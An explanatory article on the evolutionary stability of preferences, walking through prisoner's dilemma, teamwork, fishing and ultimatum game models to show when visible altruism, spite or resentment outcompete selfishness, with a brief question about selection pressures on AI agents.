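# Evolutionary stability of preferences and selection for non-selfish motives

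## Selection on preferences: the idea and its terms

The evolution of preferences is a subject within evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how types of behavior spread when the success of each depends on what others do. Economists usually take people's wants as given and work out what people with those wants will do. Theorists of preference evolution ask which wants will last if agents with different wants compete and the wants that bring more success spread.

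Agents that want only their own success end up with the most of it in some settings but not in others. Alger and Weibull (2018) surveyed the literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and concluded that selection favors pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When agents know one another's preferences, self-interest is unstable in virtually all games.

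### A game, an equilibrium and a test of stability

The prisoner's dilemma can introduce most of the terms. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other by contract. The table shows the payoff for the agent whose choice is listed on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
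| Agent defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

An agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two agents that care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither agent would like to change its own choice, given the other's choice. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the mathematician John Nash with proposing this concept in 1951 as a general solution for games. Because a Nash equilibrium depends on what the agents want, it can change when their wants change, even if the payoffs in the table stay the same.

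Evolutionary stability is a test for populations. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973, and Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the version for pairs. Imagine a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. Nearly all of them play some strategy x, and a small share ε of newcomers plays y. Write w(x, y) for the fitness of an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y, where fitness is whatever decides how fast a type spreads. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, the following holds whenever ε is small enough:

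w(x, x)·(1 − ε) + w(x, y)·ε > w(y, x)·(1 − ε) + w(y, y)·ε

The left side is the average fitness of the residents, who mostly meet each other and occasionally meet a newcomer. The right side is the average fitness of the newcomers, who face the same mix of partners. A strategy is therefore evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, it earns more than any rare newcomer.

Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma. When a small share ε of a population of defectors cooperates, the defectors average (1 − ε)·1 + ε·5 = 1 + 4ε, while the cooperators average 3ε. Cooperation is not stable, because a small share ε of defectors in a population of cooperators averages 5 − 4ε, while the cooperators average 3 − 3ε.

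Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the first term on each side dominates, so a stable x must do at least as well against x as any other strategy does. If some y does equally well against x, then x must do better than y in the rarer meetings with y, so that w(x, y) > w(y, y). Agents in a stable population therefore behave as if each were choosing the strategy that maximizes its own fitness against the others. Alger points out this "as if" reading, which probably explains much of the intuition that selection produces selfishness. In the model, though, each agent plays the strategy it was born with and has no preferences.

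### From programmed behavior to preferences

Fixed strategies are an awkward model of any creature that understands its situation. Alger notes that people face a great many kinds of interaction, and under the standard model each person would need an automatic response tailored to each kind. In the alternative model, people inherit preferences and the ability to see what a situation offers, and they work out how to behave in each case, so selection acts on behavior only indirectly.

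Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, concede that selection on preferences differs only in degree from selection on programmed strategies, since a programmed strategy could in principle list a response to every circumstance. But they doubt that evolution could produce so many programs in any reasonable time. They also describe a game in which the two kinds of model predict different outcomes. A proposer divides a sum either evenly or almost entirely in its own favor, and a responder who rejects the offer leaves both with nothing. In the long run, greedy offers almost always prevail with programmed strategies, but even splits almost always prevail when selection acts on a taste for revenge against greedy proposers and groups are small enough.

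The difference is in how proposers adjust. In a small group where everyone makes and accepts greedy offers, a new member who rejects them gives up very little each time, while the proposer loses nearly everything. The rejecting type therefore gains relative to the rest. Programmed proposers keep making greedy offers until a second mutation happens to produce a fair one, whereas proposers who choose their offers notice that rejections have become common and change what they offer.

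The models' results are sometimes closer than this. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt analyze one trust problem with a series of models, ranging from one in which players rationally choose everything, including their own trustworthiness, to one in which everything evolves blindly. The results were qualitatively very similar. They still think the choice of model matters, because the models explain behavior differently and at most one of those explanations is true of a given case.

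### The loop

Selection on preferences requires two sets of payoffs where the prisoner's dilemma had one. The first set is fitness, also called material payoff, which determines which types spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* calls the interaction with these payoffs the "base game". The second set is the agent's subjective preferences, which rank outcomes by what the agent is trying to bring about. Berninghaus and his co-authors separate the two with a single number, m, the regret a player in their trust game suffers for exploiting a partner's trust. Regret counts in full when the player chooses an action, but the modelers set m to zero when they calculate how fast the player's type spreads.

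The indirect evolutionary approach, as theorists call this kind of modeling, then runs in a loop:

1. Each agent in a population carries some preferences, which it has inherited or picked up.
2. Agents meet, usually in random pairs, to play the base game. Depending on the model, they can see each other's preferences or they cannot.
3. They play a Nash equilibrium, with each agent doing what best serves its own preferences given what the other does.
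4. Their choices produce material payoffs.
5. Preferences whose carriers earned more than average become more common, and the next round starts from the new mix.

Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, stress that agents in this process are not motivated by evolutionary success. They act on their preferences, and their actions determine their evolutionary success, which in turn affects how preferences evolve.

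Step 3 makes a large implicit assumption, that behavior adjusts much faster than preferences do. Agents reach equilibrium with whatever types are around before the shares of those types change noticeably. This is plausible enough for people, who can learn within a few encounters how to deal with a vengeful neighbor, while vengefulness itself may take generations to spread or die out. Huck and Oechssler therefore offer their model as an account of the preferences people bring into a laboratory, and leave what people learn during the experiment to other theories. The assumption also gives each type a definite average fitness for each mix of types. It is weaker than it may look, because Alger and Weibull require only that newcomers be unable to profit if the population is in equilibrium, not that populations always reach one.

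A game can have several equilibria, however, so the definition of stability has to take all of them into account. Alger and Weibull call a preference stable against a newcomer if the residents earn strictly more than the newcomers in every equilibrium, as long as the newcomers are rare enough. They call it unstable if some newcomer, however rare, earns more than the residents in at least one equilibrium. Some preferences are neither stable nor unstable.

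The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this loop. Suppose all residents want only their own payoff, so they defect and earn 1. Now add a small share ε of newcomers that value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3 and otherwise want their own payoff, and suppose everyone can see everyone's preferences. A newcomer that meets a resident knows the resident will defect, so it also defects and earns 1. When two newcomers meet, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because each values it at 6 and would get only 5 by defecting. Each then receives a fitness of 3, despite valuing the outcome at 6. Newcomers that cooperate with each other therefore average (1 − ε)·1 + ε·3 = 1 + 2ε, which is more than the residents' 1.

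Two newcomers might also both defect, since that remains an equilibrium between them, and they would then gain nothing. But by Alger and Weibull's definition, one equilibrium in which newcomers gain is enough to make the residents' preferences unstable. This argument would fail if nobody could see anyone else's preferences, because a rare newcomer would expect to meet a defector nearly every time and would defect too. In the same base game, defection was safe against every invader when selection acted on strategies.

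### What "selfish" means, and how wanting something else can pay

In this literature, an agent is selfish if its preferences coincide with its own fitness. Alger calls such an agent a "fitness-maximizer", and Alger and Weibull call it *Homo oeconomicus*. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. It excludes altruists, which value gains in others' fitness as ends in themselves, and also spiteful agents, which value others' losses and will give up some of their own fitness to cause them. A selfish agent will still cooperate whenever cooperation raises its own fitness.

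If the partner's behavior is held fixed, no agent can get more fitness than a selfish one, because the selfish agent already picks the x that makes w(x, y) as large as possible for the given y. Alger and Weibull note that when each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice, selfish preferences are stable against every type that behaves differently. In a small group, a type can still spread by reducing its rivals' fitness more than its own, as the members who rejected greedy offers did. A type can also spread if its carriers meet one another more often than chance would predict, for instance because offspring stay close to home. But in a large population that mixes at random, other preferences can have an advantage only if they change y, because partners act differently based on what they know or expect about the agent.

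The economist Thomas Schelling had described this kind of advantage decades earlier. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that a bargainer's strength can lie in "the power to bind oneself." In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making one of his own options worse, and he never pays the forfeit.

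A preference can serve the same purpose as the bet. An agent that would truly hate to pay more than $16,000 has the same incentives as the buyer who made the bet, without needing a contract. Its commitment may also be harder to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, whereas there is no third party to a person's character. He also imagines a population in which only the members of one cult regard "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage because only they can commit themselves. If membership also passed from parent to child, this would nearly be a model of preference evolution.

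Schelling also made clear that commitment has limits. If the other side can't see the commitment, whoever makes it gives up flexibility for nothing, and if both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, there is no sale. The prisoner's dilemma shows a further limit, which is that being known for one's preferences helps only when the partner's best response depends on them. A selfish partner there defects no matter whom it faces. An agent that gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own prefers cooperating with a defector, which it values at 0 + 2.5, to defecting, which it values at 1 + 0.5. So it cooperates, and its fitness against a selfish partner is 0 even though its preferences are visible.

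### Where the approach came from

Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 asked whether competition leaves only firms that behave as profit-maximizers. Gary Becker's 1976 article *Altruism, Egoism, and Genetic Fitness* proposed that biological selection might largely explain the individual preferences economists take as given, and used altruism as a test case. Collins (2011) goes through Becker's example in *Rotten kids and altruism*. An egoist could gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. The altruist has been giving the egoist money and, once poorer, would give less. If the egoist would lose more than $800 in gifts, he does not act, and the altruist avoids the $5,000 loss because of his altruism.

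The logic is close to Schelling's, and it fails easily. Collins observes that the egoist would go ahead if the two sums were reversed, and that in a group of ten, any one egoist's share of the gifts is probably too small to deter that egoist. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, make the more basic objection that Becker explained why selection need not eliminate altruism, but not how altruism could have spread. They name Jack Hirshleifer as the other early advocate. In *Economics from a Biological Viewpoint* (1977), he wanted economists to use biology to study exchange and the division of labor as well as preferences.

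Formal models followed. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a rational agent would want a conscience. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari showed in 1992 that a taste for reciprocity can be evolutionarily stable when players know each other's preferences. Their chapter set the pattern for later work, but the name "indirect evolutionary approach" came afterwards. Alger and Weibull credit the name to Güth and Kliemt's 1998 article. Other accounts credit Güth's 1995 paper, *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, whose title and abstract refer to the approach without using the word "indirect".

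Selection on preferences can work through genes, culture or markets. If preferences are genetic, fitness means surviving and leaving offspring. If they are cultural, Alger and Weibull write, it means leaving cultural offspring, and Huck and Oechssler have in mind children who model themselves on parents or peers. In markets, profitable firms grow and others copy them, while unprofitable firms close. Economists rarely model how preferences spread. They use material payoff as the measure of success and assume that whatever earns more becomes more common. Their results can therefore apply to any of these channels, but in each application it remains open whether the payoff in the model drives the spread.

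AI agents may face this kind of selection as developers and users copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. Dan Hendrycks has argued that this process will favor selfish agents. Will it still favor them if an agent's success depends on how people and other agents respond to what it wants?

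## When visible altruism or spite beats selfishness

In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent defects against everyone, so an altruist gains nothing by being known as one. In most joint work, though, one person's best choice depends on what the other does. For example, the best amount of effort to put into a jointly owned shop depends on how much the other owner puts in, which depends on what that owner cares about. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, analyzed interactions of this sort and let selection act on how much the players care about each other. They found that whether altruism survives depends on whether the players' efforts reinforce or undercut each other.

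### The game and its solution

Two agents each choose how much effort to make. Call one agent's effort x and its partner's y. The agent's fitness is

w(x, y) = (m + ky)x − x²

The last term is the cost of effort, which rises more and more steeply as effort increases. Each unit of effort returns m, a positive number, plus k, a number between −1 and 1, for every unit of effort the partner makes. If k is positive, the partner's effort makes the agent's effort more productive, as when two people carry a beam. Economists call such efforts strategic complements. If k is negative, the partner's effort makes the agent's effort less productive, as when two people fish the same pond, and the efforts are called strategic substitutes.

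The agent tries to maximize its own fitness plus α times its partner's:

u(x, y) = w(x, y) + α·w(y, x)

The degree of altruism, α, is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an agent that cares about both agents equally, and negative for a spiteful agent. Both agents know both degrees of altruism, and they choose their efforts at the same time.

To find what an agent does, hold y fixed. A little more effort changes the agent's own fitness at the rate m + ky − 2x and its partner's at the rate ky. The agent stops adding effort when the first rate plus α times the second reaches zero:

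m + ky − 2x + αky = 0, so x = m/2 + ½k(1 + α)·y

The factor ½k(1 + α) is the agent's responsiveness, the amount by which it changes its effort when its partner works one unit harder. Alger notes that this rule has the same form as the ones biologists use to model animals that adjust to each other's last move. The partner, with a degree of altruism β, follows the same rule with β in place of α. Solving the two equations together gives the equilibrium effort of an agent of degree α that faces a partner of degree β:

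x*(α, β) = [2 + (1 + α)k]m / [4 − (1 + α)(1 + β)k²]

Now suppose that everyone has the same α, except for a newcomer whose slightly different degree leads it to work slightly harder. The condition above says that m + ky − 2x equals −αky, so an extra unit of effort costs the newcomer αky in fitness. But its partner responds with ½k(1 + α) units of its own, and each of those is worth kx to the newcomer. The two agents are nearly alike, so x and y are nearly equal, and the cost balances the gain when

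α = ½k(1 + α), so α* = k/(2 − k)

The stable degree of altruism equals the partner's responsiveness, which is how much the partner's effort changes when the agent changes its own.

This balance rules out only small departures. To rule out large ones, Alger calculates how much more the residents earn than a newcomer with any degree β between −1 and 1. The difference is a positive number times [(1 + β)k − 2β]², which is zero only if β equals the residents' own degree, k/(2 − k), so every other newcomer earns less than the residents.

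α* has the same sign as k, so the formula predicts altruism for complements and spite for substitutes. Bester and Güth missed the spiteful case because they only considered values of α from 0 to 1. For negative k, they reported that selfishness (α = 0), the lowest value they allowed, is stable. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, pointed this out, and Possajennikov worked out the spiteful solution.

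### What an altruist gains by being known

If m = 1 and k = 0.5, then α* is 1/3. In a pair of selfish agents, each exerts an effort of 0.667. In a pair of altruists of degree 1/3, each exerts 0.75. In a mixed pair, the altruist exerts 0.727 and the selfish agent 0.682. The table shows the fitness of the agent listed on the left.

| | Partner is altruistic | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic agent | 0.4688 | 0.4463 |
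| Selfish agent | 0.4649 | 0.4444 |

Rare altruists can spread even though the selfish agent does better in every mixed pair, 0.4649 to 0.4463, because a type spreads according to its average fitness in the whole population. When altruists are rare, nearly all agents of both types meet selfish partners. In those meetings a selfish agent gets 0.4444 and an altruist gets 0.4463. The selfish agents that meet an altruist get more than either, but they are too few to raise the selfish average above the altruists'.

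Selfishness also does worse than altruism once altruists are common. A selfish agent among altruists gets 0.4649, while the altruists get 0.4688 from one another. They recognize the selfish agent and make an effort of 0.727 for it instead of 0.75. Altruism therefore has the higher fitness in both columns of the table, so it spreads from any starting mix until everyone is an altruist. Alger and Weibull stress that altruists succeed because of the change they cause in selfish partners, not because they meet each other, since a rare altruist in a large, well-mixed population almost never meets another.

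The altruist's gain of 0.0018 over the selfish residents is the sum of two effects. If the partner's effort stayed at 0.667, the altruist would lose 0.0037 in fitness by working harder than a selfish agent. But the altruist's extra effort raises the return on the partner's effort, so the partner works harder too, which adds 0.0055 to the altruist's fitness. This second effect is the commitment effect, the same kind of gain that Schelling's house buyer made with his bet.

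If nobody can see the altruist's type, its partner has no reason to expect extra effort and keeps its own effort at 0.667. The altruist then chooses 0.722 and gets 0.4414, which is less than the 0.4444 that the selfish agents around it get. Its partner still benefits from the extra effort. Possajennikov's working paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, shows that only selfishness is stable in a game of this kind when preferences are hidden. An altruist of degree 1/3 would have to be recognized in about 63 percent of its matches to break even.

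An agent can respond to its partner's preferences by observing only the partner's behavior. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, point out that in games like this one, agents that keep adjusting to each other's last move end up at the equilibrium. Suppose the selfish partner starts with an effort of 0.667, as it would with another selfish agent. The altruist responds with 0.722, the partner moves up to 0.681, and the altruist moves to 0.727, by which point both are almost at their equilibrium efforts. The partner only needs to see how hard the altruist works, provided the relationship lasts long enough for most of the payoff to come after the adjustment.

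More altruism is not always better. An agent that weights its partner's fitness equally with its own would get only 0.4286 among selfish agents, less than they get from each other, because its extra effort lowers its fitness by more than the partner's response raises it. An altruist gets more than selfish residents get from each other only if its degree of altruism is below about 0.52. A population of complete altruists would do best, at 0.5 each, but a selfish newcomer would get 0.5102 in it and spread. Selection raises this population's payoff a little under half the way from the selfish level to the best that two equal partners can reach.

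The advantage is also small. A rare altruist of degree 1/3 outearns the selfish residents by 0.4 percent, so the advantage would disappear if having the preference or making it visible reduced the altruist's earnings by more than that.

### Why small populations reverse the result

The argument that beating one's partner hardly matters works only in a large population. In a population of two, the altruist and the selfish agent meet only each other, so the selfish average is just the selfish agent's 0.4649.

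Suppose there are N agents, exactly one of them is an altruist of degree 1/3, and each agent is equally likely to meet any other. The altruist always meets a selfish agent and gets 0.4463. A selfish agent meets the altruist with probability 1/(N − 1), so the selfish average is

0.4444 + 0.0204/(N − 1)

where 0.0204 is what a selfish agent gains from having an altruist as its partner. With 12 members the selfish agents are still very slightly ahead. The altruist outearns them only if the population has at least 13 members.

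This threshold depends on how altruistic the newcomer is. A newcomer with a degree of altruism of 0.05 needs a population of only six. In a population of five, both altruistic and spiteful newcomers fall behind the selfish average. In smaller populations, spite becomes an advantage, even in this game of teamwork. In a population of four, a mildly spiteful newcomer with α = −0.1 gets 0.4427, less than the 0.4444 it would get by being selfish. But it lowers its partners' payoffs more than its own, and its three selfish neighbors average 0.4425.

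Mark Schaffer adapted the definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations in 1988. His analysis depends on an asymmetry that is negligible in large populations. A lone newcomer never meets its own type, but any resident might meet the newcomer. The newcomer's effect on its partners therefore changes the average fitness it has to beat, but not its own fitness. Helping them raises that average and harming them lowers it, and the effect is stronger when there are fewer residents. Huck and Oechssler's rejecters of greedy offers spread in small groups for the same reason.

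The asymmetry can produce kindness and hostility together. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, applied Schaffer's definition to two groups in conflict and derived altruism toward one's own group members and spite toward the rival group.

Selfishness can also be unstable in a small population when preferences are hidden. Alger and Weibull report a theorem by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showing that, for a large class of games with hidden preferences, there is always some population size above which selfishness is stable.

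### Spite on a shared lake

Alger's example of spite uses the same fitness function with m = 10 and k = −1/2. Two people fish in the same lake, and the more one of them catches, the less the other gets for an hour's work. Two selfish fishers each make an effort of 4 and get a fitness of 16.

A newcomer with α = −1/2 would give up one unit of its own fitness to reduce its partner's by more than two. When it meets a selfish fisher, its effort is 4.52. The selfish fisher sees that the fish will be scarcer and cuts back to 3.87. The newcomer gets about 16.02, slightly more than the residents' 16, so it spreads. Its overfishing alone would have lowered its fitness by 0.27, but its partner's cutback raises it by 0.29. The partner ends up with 14.98.

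Because the spiteful fisher gains while its partner loses, it earns more than the average selfish fisher in a population of any size, even two.

This newcomer can enter the population but can't take it over. Two fishers with α = −1/2 get 14.81 each when they meet, less than the 14.98 a selfish fisher gets against one of them. If these were the only two types, the spiteful share would settle at about 13 percent. The stable degree of spite is milder, at k/(2 − k) = −0.2. A newcomer with that degree gets 16.07 among selfish fishers and keeps its advantage as it becomes common.

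Everyone is then worse off. When all fishers have α = −0.2, each makes an effort of 4.17 and gets 15.63, compared with 16 if all had stayed selfish. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* shows that, for the game in general, stable altruism leaves both players better off than selfishness would, and stable spite leaves both worse off. Selection removes selfishness from both the teamwork and fishing populations, but it moves the first closer to its best outcome and the second further away. Proving that selfishness is unstable therefore doesn't prove that something kinder replaces it.

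### The rule for complements and substitutes

In 2012 Alger and Weibull extended this pattern from the one fitness function to every smooth game in which each pair of agents has a single equilibrium and each agent's choice affects the other's fitness. Among preferences of the form "own fitness plus α times the partner's", a stable α must be positive if the choices are strategic complements, negative if they are substitutes, and zero if neither choice affects the return on the other.

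Compared with a selfish agent, an altruist shifts its effort in whichever direction helps its partner. If the efforts are complements, the partner responds by shifting its own effort in the same direction, which helps the altruist in a symmetric game. If they are substitutes, the partner shifts in the opposite direction, which hurts the altruist. A spiteful agent initially shifts its effort the other way, so these effects are reversed.

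It follows that the rule doesn't depend on whether effort does good or harm. When two neighbors share a road, each one's repairs help the other, but the better the road already is, the less they gain from further work, so their efforts are substitutes. If one neighbor is known to be spiteful and does little, the other has to do more, whereas an altruist's diligent repairs lead the other to do less. Alger includes this kind of free-riding among the situations in which only spite can be stable. Conversely, two rivals who arm against each other do each other harm, but if each one's weapons make the other's more worth having, their efforts are complements. A rival known to be somewhat altruistic then arms less, and the other arms less in response.

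Alger and Weibull suggest that the rule might explain differences between human populations. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so they expect more altruism to survive among people who lived by it than among people who gathered scarce roots and berries, where whatever one person gathers leaves less for others. They infer this from the model and have no measurements of altruism in the two kinds of community.

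Firms can produce the same effect by design. Alger and Weibull describe a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in which the owners of two competing firms decide whether to reward their managers for profit, sales revenue or a mixture. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. Two managers who maximize profit each produce 3.33 units and earn 11.11 for their firms. If one owner instead pays for revenue alone, and the rival knows it, that firm's manager produces 4.67 units, the rival cuts back to 2.67, and the firm's profit rises to 12.44. But the other owner has the same incentive, so in this example's equilibrium both pay for revenue alone and each firm earns 8. Neither manager wishes the other firm harm, but their visible focus on sales has the same effect as spite in the lake example.

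### Selfishness is unstable in almost every smooth game

The results so far concern only preferences that put a weight on the other agent's fitness. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, study other families, such as a concern for status or an inflated view of one's own abilities. They let an agent maximize its fitness plus another term, which they call a disposition. The disposition can be almost any smooth function of the two agents' choices, and its strength can be positive, negative or zero. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every disposition, some nonzero strength gives an agent with a selfish partner higher fitness than selfishness would.

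"Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a game and a disposition picked at random have zero probability of being an exception. For example, the teamwork game is an exception when k is exactly 0, but not when k has any other value, however small.

The proof compares two effects of a slight disposition. If it changes the agent's choice by a small amount, the direct cost is negligible, because a selfish agent is already at the top of its fitness curve, where the curve is flat. The partner's response is generally not negligible, since nothing makes the agent's fitness flat with respect to what its partner does. In symbols, a slight disposition changes the agent's fitness at the rate

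w₁·(change in own choice) + w₂·(change in partner's choice)

where w₁ and w₂ are the slopes of fitness with respect to the two choices. At the selfish equilibrium w₁ is zero, and only the second term remains.

In the teamwork example, the direct loss from altruism shrinks faster than the gain as altruism weakens. When the degree of altruism falls from 1/3 to 0.05, the gain from the partner's response falls to about a seventh of its size, from 0.0055 to 0.00075, while the loss from working harder falls to less than a fortieth, from 0.0037 to 0.00008. So however weak the partner's response is, a slight enough degree of altruism gains more than it loses. If the response is harmful, the same reasoning applies to a slight degree of spite.

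The theorem implies that if fitter types always grow faster than less fit ones, and every strength of the disposition is present at the start, the population can't converge to one in which everyone is selfish. Heifetz and colleagues prove this for any such process, whether it works through inheritance, education or imitation. In one worked example, it holds even when agents read each other's preferences with some error. The theorem doesn't establish which disposition wins or rule out selfish agents persisting alongside others.

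Which disposition evolves can depend on which ones are available. In their other 2007 paper, Heifetz and colleagues use the same fitness function but let agents differ in how they perceive m, the basic return on effort. Every agent cares only about its own fitness, but some overestimate m and others underestimate it. The population converges to optimists whether k is positive or negative. With the numbers used above, they overestimate m by about 9 percent in the teamwork game and about 5 percent in the fishing game. Optimists work harder than realists, and the optimist benefits from the other player's response in both games, because a teammate responds by working harder too and a fellow fisher by fishing less.

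So self-deluded fishers and spiteful fishers prosper for the same reason: others expect them to fish hard and respond by fishing less. This weakens the case that these models explain altruism or spite in particular. They explain why agents can benefit from being visibly committed to more or less effort than a selfish, clear-sighted agent would choose. Altruism, spite and overconfidence can each provide that commitment, so selection in a model that allows only one of them will favour that one.

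The theorem also requires that agents can vary their choices by small amounts. If a selfish agent is already at the limit of what it can do, a slight disposition changes nothing. The prisoner's dilemma offers only two choices, and with its standard payoffs, an agent that gives its partner's payoff less than a quarter of the weight of its own still defects against everyone. Heifetz and colleagues exclude such games from the proof, along with indefinitely repeated games, which usually have so many equilibria that no one can predict how a partner would respond to a slight change in preferences. Where the choice is to cooperate or defect, or to honor trust or exploit it, a preference can change how others behave only if it is strong enough to reverse the decision.

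## Reciprocity, punishment and conscience as commitments

Some preferences depend on what the partner has done. An agent may want to hurt a partner that treated it badly, or feel unable to cheat one that trusted it. The altruist's commitment in the teamwork game made it work harder than suited it in every match. A vengeful agent sacrifices nothing until someone provokes it, and if everyone knows it is vengeful, perhaps no one will.

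The standard example is the ultimatum game described earlier, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer can offer only 5 or 2.

### A taste for rejecting unfair offers

A selfish responder accepts 2, because 2 is more than nothing. A selfish proposer that knows this offers 2 and keeps 8.

Suppose the responder resents a stingy offer so much that rejecting it is worth 3 to the responder. It would then reject an offer of 2. A proposer that knows this gets 5 by offering 5 and nothing by offering 2, so it offers 5. The responder gets 5, where a selfish one would get 2, and never has to reject anything. If rejecting the offer were worth only 1, the responder would accept 2, and a proposer that knew this would offer 2.

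The taste lowers a responder's payoff when proposers can't see it. A proposer who offers 2 to a stranger keeps 8 if the stranger accepts and nothing otherwise. On average, this beats the sure 5 from offering 5 as long as fewer than three-eighths of responders are resentful. A rare resentful responder therefore keeps getting offers of 2, rejects them and earns nothing. If proposers recognize it with probability p and then offer 5, it averages 5p, while a selfish responder gets 2, so the taste is an advantage only if p is above 40 percent.

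When more than three-eighths of the responders they can't read are resentful, proposers offer all of those responders 5. No one then has to carry out the threat to reject a low offer, so resentful responders lose nothing even if their resentment is completely hidden. In a large population, hidden resentment can't spread when it is rare, but it can persist once it is common.

Güth and Yaari's 1992 model of reciprocity avoided the problem of how resentment gets started by letting players recognize each other's preferences. In the example, resentful responders then get 5 and selfish ones get 2, whatever the mix of types, so resentment takes over. In 1995, Güth studied both visible and hidden preferences in a game where a player who has been harmed can retaliate, but too late to prevent the damage. He again found that players with an incentive to retaliate were more successful.

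Huck and Oechssler doubt that players can usually recognize each other, because every responder would like to seem vengeful. There is some evidence of partial recognition from a 2018 experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues, in which people who saw only photographs did better than chance at guessing who had rejected an unfair offer. But this is far from showing that proposers in ordinary life could recognize vengeful responders often enough for a taste for vengeance to raise fitness.

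### Hidden resentment in small groups

In Huck and Oechssler's own model, players know how many members of their group are vengeful but not which ones. Each player plays the game with every other member twice, once as proposer and once as responder, and makes the same offer to everyone.

The table applies their rules to a group of four, with offers of 5 or 2 out of 10. It shows what each member earns in total from its six games.

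| Resentful members | Each resentful member earns | Each selfish member earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 |
| 1 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 26 | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |

The first resentful member gives up 6 by rejecting three offers of 2, but each of its three neighbors loses 8, so its type becomes more common. Once three members are resentful, everyone's best offer is 5. The rejections then stop, both types earn the same, and selection between them ends. The remaining selfish member still receives fair offers because its neighbors would reject low ones.

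A hidden punisher earns more than its neighbors only if the harm it does to each of them exceeds its own total cost. With N members and offers of 2, this requires 8 > 2(N − 1), so the group can have at most four members. In general, N must be smaller than the whole sum divided by the stingy offer. If the stingy offer were one cent out of $10, the group could have up to 999 members.

Huck and Oechssler extend the result to populations of any size, provided they consist of groups below this limit. A single vengeful newcomer can move a selfish group toward fair offers, while moving it back takes at least two mutations, so if mutations are extremely rare, the population spends almost all its time with fair offers. The result gives little indication of how quickly this happens, since members of groups that are still wholly selfish earn 30 while a neighboring group loses earnings during its transition.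 If groups are larger than the limit, both fair and selfish groups can last.

So the result still holds when types are hidden, but it assumes that players know the makeup of their group, which Huck and Oechssler admit is demanding. The restriction to two offers also matters. In a group of four, a resentful member who rejected offers of 3 would lose 9 in all, while each neighbor would lose only 7, so this kind of resentment couldn't spread if proposers were free to offer 3. Hidden resentment protects a responder from very stingy offers, and it leads to an even split only because proposers can't offer anything in between.

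### Are rejections just cheap mistakes?

People reject unfair offers. Huck and Oechssler cite figures compiled from three earlier studies in which responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the sum, and 43 percent of proposers offered an even split.

One rival explanation is that rejecting low offers can persist even if being vengeful brings no advantage. A responder loses little by rejecting a tiny offer, so selection removes the habit slowly, but the proposer loses a lot. As long as mutation keeps supplying a few responders who reject such offers, proposers do better by offering more than the minimum, and offers rise.

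Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt two well-known evolutionary models of the ultimatum game and found that the models' results came mainly from how mutants were generated. In one model, a mutant's minimum acceptable offer was equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole sum. The average mutant therefore demanded half, however little its parent had demanded, so mutation pushed low demands up. When mutants differed only slightly from their parents, selection had to be much weaker to produce the demands people make in experiments.

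Akdeniz and van Veelen also compared the distribution of responders' minimum demands with the laboratory evidence. If rejections are only mistakes with little effect on payoffs, the most common minimum should be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. Experiments don't find this pattern. They conclude that an adequate model needs some way for responders to benefit from being the type who rejects low offers, as they do when proposers can learn how little a responder will accept.

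The experiment in *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026) fits the idea that commitments are least wasteful when others can see them. It compares the ordinary ultimatum game with versions that let players commit in advance. In late rounds, players who could commit wasted almost none of the available money, while those in the ordinary game still wasted a significant amount. But players did not divide the money as the theory predicted, and some proposers committed when they could not gain by it.

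### Reciprocity without a concern for equality

Responders care about what the proposer could have done as well as about the size of the offer. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006) cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which proposers chose between offering 20 percent and one alternative. Responders rejected the 20 percent most often when the alternative was an even split and least often when it was to give nothing, though some rejected it even then. This suggests that responders want to repay good or bad intentions and also dislike unequal outcomes as such.

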